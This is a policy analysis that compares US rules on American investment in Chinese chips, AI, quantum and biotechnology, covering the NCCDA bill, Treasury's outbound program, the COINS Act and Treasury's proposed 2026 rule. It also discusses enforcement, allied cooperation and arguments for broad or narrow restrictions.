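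Segal's worry that investors from third countries would replace Americans applies less to private investment in sensitive Chinese technologies than to the stock market. Bauerle Danzman used figures from PitchBook, a company that tracks private deals, to look at chips, quantum technology and some kinds of AI. American investment in these Chinese sectors was small and came almost entirely through venture capital. Nearly all of it went to chips, and the other sectors together received only about $700 million in 2020. Yet Americans supplied more than half of the foreign money, and she saw no sign of their share shrinking as Washington prepared restrictions.

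Chinese investors are a more likely replacement. American investors took part in funding rounds worth $20 billion in 2020, or 29 percent of the $68 billion that Chinese start-ups raised, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The $20 billion includes other investors' money in those rounds, so the direct American contribution was smaller. It excludes American money in funds run by Chinese managers. Even so, Chinese start-ups raised most of their capital in rounds without a disclosed American investor. Under a ban, a particular chip company might lose an experienced backer without the whole industry running short of cash.

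The entity-based restrictions she prefers are harder to apply to start-ups. The publicly traded companies on the 2020 order's list have to publish accounts and name their main businesses, while private companies disclose much less. PitchBook gathers its data from filings, news articles and press releases, so it misses deals that nobody announces.

Known deals suggest a steep fall in American investment in China. In PitchBook's data, investment through venture capital, private equity and acquisitions was 70 percent lower in 2023 than in 2021. The Congressional Research Service reports that American private equity investment fell from $140 billion in 2019 to under $1 billion in 2024, before Treasury's outbound rules took effect. Bauerle Danzman attributes the decline in active investment to American policy changes and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies. She considered the remaining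 problem modest, especially outside semiconductors, but cautioned that even a small deal can matter if it brings money and expertise to an important company.

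## How do the bills and Treasury's rules compare with her tests?

Under the NCCDA, officials would have examined American investments before they happened. Treasury's outbound program instead has investors apply published definitions of sensitive work to their own deals. The COINS Act and the rule proposed on 22 October 2026 keep Treasury's method but extend it to more countries and technologies.

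| | NCCDA bill, 2023 | Treasury's program, 2025 | COINS Act, 2025 | Proposed rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An interagency committee, deal by deal | Investors, applying Treasury's definitions | As before | As before |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Maduro, and others like them | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro | Same as the Act, without Venezuela |
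| Sectors | Chips, AI, quantum, batteries, critical minerals, drug ingredients, cars | Chips, AI, quantum | Adds supercomputing and hypersonics; Treasury may add others | Adds biotechnology |
| Listed shares | No express exemption | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless they bring special governance rights |
| Duty | Notice 90 days ahead, then possible review | Notice afterwards, or a ban | Notice or a ban | Notice or a ban, with a ban for all AI |

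Rosa DeLauro and two House colleagues introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act in May 2023. The bill's review committee would have included thirteen agencies, among them the Department of Agriculture. After receiving a complete notice, the committee would have had 45 days to decide whether to review the deal. It could also have imposed conditions and reviewed deals that nobody had reported.

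The bill also went well beyond investment. A new arrangement to provide marketing or maintenance to a Chinese carmaker could have required notice, unless the committee's regulations treated it as ordinary business. Much of the bill's scope therefore depended on exemptions that officials had yet to write.

### What Treasury's program covers now

Executive Order 14105 directed Treasury to ban investments that posed an acute security risk and to require notice of less dangerous ones. Investors file a notice within 30 days after a deal closes, so the government learns of the deal too late to stop it.

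The chip ban covers Chinese companies that make chip-design software or manufacturing equipment, or that do advanced packaging. It also covers those that design chips at or above the performance levels in US export controls. The fabrication limits also follow export controls: logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND memory with at least 128 layers. Investment in work on most other chips requires notice. The ban on supercomputers starts at 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, in a machine of up to 41,600 cubic feet.

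For AI, the program's rules depend on a system's intended use and the computing power used to train it. Investors may not back a company developing a system meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train (10^24 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data). Above 10^23 operations, they must give notice. CSIS's *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade* (2024), by Barath Harithas, roughly compares 10^23 to GPT-3 and 10^25 to GPT-4. As of April 2024, it listed 19 Chinese models between those two figures and no known Chinese model above 10^25. These two thresholds would therefore have required notice of investments in the developers of China's largest known models at the time, but banned none of those investments on training compute alone.

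Quantum technology has no notice tier. Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical components for them. Sensors and networks fall under the ban mainly when they have military, intelligence or surveillance uses, or when the network is for secure communications or linking quantum computers.

### What would change under the new law

The COINS Act became law on 18 December 2025 but had no immediate effect on investors, according to the law firm Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It leaves most of the technical detail to Treasury, and its provisions last seven years. Rival bills had proposed notice requirements, bans by sector or sanctions on particular companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress combined all three in the act, which authorises sanctions on some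 companies with Chinese ties.

Treasury's biggest proposed change would drop the computing thresholds for AI and ban investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, which the Trump administration now calls a "super intelligence" system. The definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots and self-driving cars, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

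Biotechnology would also go straight into the banned category, although Rhodium had expected Treasury to start by requiring notice so that officials could learn where the risks lay. The category would include using biological systems to make vaccines, biofuels or bio-cement, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

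For chips, the ban would extend to high-bandwidth memory and some optical components for data centres, while the notice requirement would cover chip testing and equipment for older chips. The ban would still cover quantum sensors only when they have military, intelligence or surveillance uses.

The proposal would also widen Treasury's definition of a Chinese company to include any company, wherever it is based, whose management a Chinese person or entity can direct, by contract or otherwise. Treasury's review of the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, ran into difficulty over whether the rules applied.

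Reports differ on the proposed $50,000 minimum. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the rule would apply only to investments above that amount. Inside BCI's more detailed *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) says the minimum applies only to deals that require notice. If that is right, a $20,000 stake in a Chinese AI start-up would still be illegal.

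The law firm Wiley describes the changes in covered technologies and countries as "modest" in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). That is fair for the framework, but much less so for the AI and biotechnology bans. Comments close on 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until then the current program stays in force, and the new rules would not be retroactive.

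### Two investments under four designs

Suppose a California venture fund pays $5 million for a minority stake and a board seat in a start-up in Shenzhen. The start-up sells software that helps warehouses plan deliveries and trained its own model with 10^24 operations. Suppose also that an American index fund buys $5 million of shares in a Chinese chipmaker listed in Hong Kong.

Under the NCCDA, the venture fund would have had to tell the committee at least 90 days before investing. The committee might have let the deal through, possibly on condition that the fund give up its board seat. The bill covered any purchase of equity made for gain and had no express exemption for listed shares. But the index fund couldn't have given 90 days' notice each time its index changed, so officials would almost certainly have needed to exempt it.

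Treasury's current program allows the venture investment but requires notice, because the model falls between the thresholds for notice and prohibition. The index fund can buy its shares without notifying Treasury. The COINS Act by itself changes neither result, because it leaves the thresholds to Treasury and keeps the exemption for listed shares.

Under the proposed rule, the venture fund couldn't invest in the delivery-planning software at all, but the index fund could still buy shares in the chipmaker, which may be much more important to China's armed forces. Treasury treats the two differently because the venture investor brings advice and the index fund doesn't. The distinction also fits Segal's finding that other investors can easily replace Americans in the stock market. The index fund would have to stay out only if the chipmaker were on a sanctions list, such as the one under the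 2020 order on Chinese military companies.

### How Treasury enforces the rules

An investor is responsible for what it knows and for what it would have learned from a reasonable and diligent inquiry. For the Shenzhen deal, the fund should ask how the start-up trained its model and who its customers are, check the answers against public information, and get written assurances.

The rules also cover investments that Americans make through other entities. An American parent company must report its foreign subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent it from making deals that would be illegal for an American. An American who puts money into a foreign fund can also be covered if they know the fund is likely to invest in China. The rules exempt commitments of up to $2 million and funds that give a binding promise not to use the money for banned deals.

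American executives at foreign companies already can't knowingly direct a banned deal. The proposal would also make them personally notify Treasury when they direct a notifiable one.

Treasury can order an investor to unwind a banned deal. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, which rises with inflation, or twice the deal's value, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

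The only penalty Treasury has announced so far is small. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai AI and robotics company. Amidi failed to notify Treasury and had to pay $200,000, more than twice the investment, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 but didn't announce it until October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

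Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, which suggests that it can detect even small investments made through a foreign fund, though one case doesn't show how many it misses. The investment itself was legal, and the offence was failing to report it. The proposed rule would probably ban the investment, because Noematrix develops AI.

Treasury received about 100 notices in the program's first 21 months, or about five a month, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Few Americans may still have been making such investments, or some may not have been reporting them. It is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

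Congress authorised up to $150 million to implement the COINS Act, but the administration requested less than $10 million and authority to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). An office of that size can process five notices a month, but it would have struggled with the NCCDA, under which officials might have had to consider every covered deal with a Chinese battery maker or car company.

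### Companies or technologies?

Segal's team preferred to restrict particular users or companies, whereas Treasury's program mostly restricts technologies. Treasury's current AI rules still partly reflect her concern, because an investor has to ask whether a system is meant for an army or a surveillance agency. Under the proposal, the intended use would no longer matter for AI, so a company whose AI reads hospital scans would be treated the same as one whose AI guides missiles.

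The proposal does use lists of companies in one respect. A deal that would normally require only notice becomes illegal if the Chinese company or an affiliate is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or certain other government lists. This is close to what Segal's team wanted, since the rule is stricter for companies the government has already identified as dangerous. But it makes no difference in AI or biotechnology, where Treasury would ban the investment anyway.

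Her preference is less persuasive for start-ups than for listed companies. As Kilcrease pointed out, officials may not know that a start-up exists, and Manus showed how easily one can move abroad. There is therefore a fairly strong case for departing from Segal's approach in venture capital, but it supports having a technical definition much more than having one that includes all AI.

Banning every AI investment would also deprive the government of information, because Treasury would no longer receive notices about AI deals. Harithas thought these notices would give the government a detailed picture of investment in China and might reveal technical developments it had missed.

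### Can investors predict what is allowed?

The last part of Segal's test, on the rule of law, favours predictable rules. Treasury's program does better here than the NCCDA, which would have let a committee weigh the risks of each case and decide. An investor can usually work out how Treasury's rules apply to a deal before signing it.

Without the computing thresholds, the venture fund wouldn't need to estimate how many operations a start-up used, a number the start-up might not know or want to share. But a ban on anything that runs on a model would create a new difficulty, because so many companies now build AI into their products. For example, an American investing in a Chinese maker of farm machinery might have to find out whether its tractors use AI to steer.

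The wider definition of a Chinese company is also harder to apply. An investor can more easily check who owns half of a company's shares than whether someone in Beijing can direct its managers through a contract. The COINS Act allows Treasury to publish a database of covered companies, but Treasury doesn't plan to for now.

Congress did provide some help for investors, who will be able to ask Treasury for confidential feedback on a proposed deal, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). The feedback will not be binding, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), which restates Treasury's announcement. Skadden expects a related advisory opinion procedure to be "narrow and limited".

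### Will allies join?

Segal's doubts about acting alone remain relevant because the EU, Britain and Japan had no comparable ban when the American one took effect in January 2025. At their May 2023 summit in Japan, the G7 leaders agreed that measures on outbound investment could be important alongside export controls and inbound screening, but they did not commit to ban anything. Britain clarified in 2024 that its existing investment security law could reach some outbound deals. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review past investments in chips, AI and quantum technology.

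The COINS Act directs the executive branch to encourage other countries to develop similar programs. Rhodium expects the Trump administration to go further and press trading partners to align their rules, using the economic security clauses in its trade deals. This pressure might produce more cooperation than Segal's team found in 2021. It could also fail where an ally's companies gain when American investors stay out.

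Biotechnology is the clearest example. Rhodium reports that Treasury worries that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese innovation while European competitors kept theirs. By Segal's tests, biotechnology is a poor candidate for a ban, because Americans would lose something valuable and other countries' companies could take their place. Her team also stopped short of a ban in its genomic data case.

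The answer is less clear for AI start-ups. Americans supplied most of the foreign money in the sectors Bauerle Danzman studied, so allies matter less there than in the stock market. A ban might work reasonably well without allies if American investors' experience is hard to replace. Harithas doubts that it is still hard to replace, because China may now have enough industry veterans to coach its own start-ups.

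### How broad should the rules be?

The broad case appears in a letter that FDD Action (2025), a Washington advocacy group, published three weeks before the COINS Act became law. Its 22 signatories included researchers at the Hudson Institute and the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the US military. They told congressional leaders that American investors had put billions of dollars into companies tied to China's armed forces and surveillance system. They argued that the Chinese Communist Party hides who owns companies and which have military links, so investors may not know what they are funding.

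That last point is a good reason for a broad rule, because if investors can't tell a civilian AI company from a military supplier, a ban limited to military uses will miss some of the companies it is meant to stop. The rest of the case is weaker. The letter refers to investigations but names no Chinese company, and the signatories don't discuss whether other investors would replace the American money. They also argue that Americans shouldn't pay for repression in any case. Segal's team accepted a similar argument, but only for specific companies. That argument can justify a ban on investing in a firm that tracks Uyghurs, but it gives little reason to ban investment in a start-up that plans warehouse deliveries.

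Harithas made many of the arguments for narrow rules in 2024, when Treasury was still choosing its thresholds. He called computing limits "somewhat arbitrary", because no particular amount of training turns a model into a weapon. A small specialised model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The limits also become outdated quickly, as only 11 models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2020, compared with 81 by 2024. He also questioned the benefits of a ban, noting that American venture investment in China had already fallen from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022.

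Treasury's proposal addresses his criticism of the thresholds by removing them, but it bans everything. Treasury could instead have kept the ban on military, intelligence and surveillance uses and required notice of all other AI investments. That would be closer to Segal's targeted decoupling and would give officials the data they lack. The weakness of this approach, which the letter's signatories identified, is that a company's stated purpose can be false.

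In biotechnology, the ban would also do little about one of the complaints behind it. The law firm Dechert (2026) reports that in May 2026 the House Select Committee on China urged Treasury to ban investment in the sector, in a letter that focused on pharmaceutical licensing. But Inside BCI reports that licensing contracts generally don't count as investments under the proposal. An American drug company could therefore still pay a Chinese laboratory for the rights to a new medicine, even though a venture fund could not buy a small stake in it.
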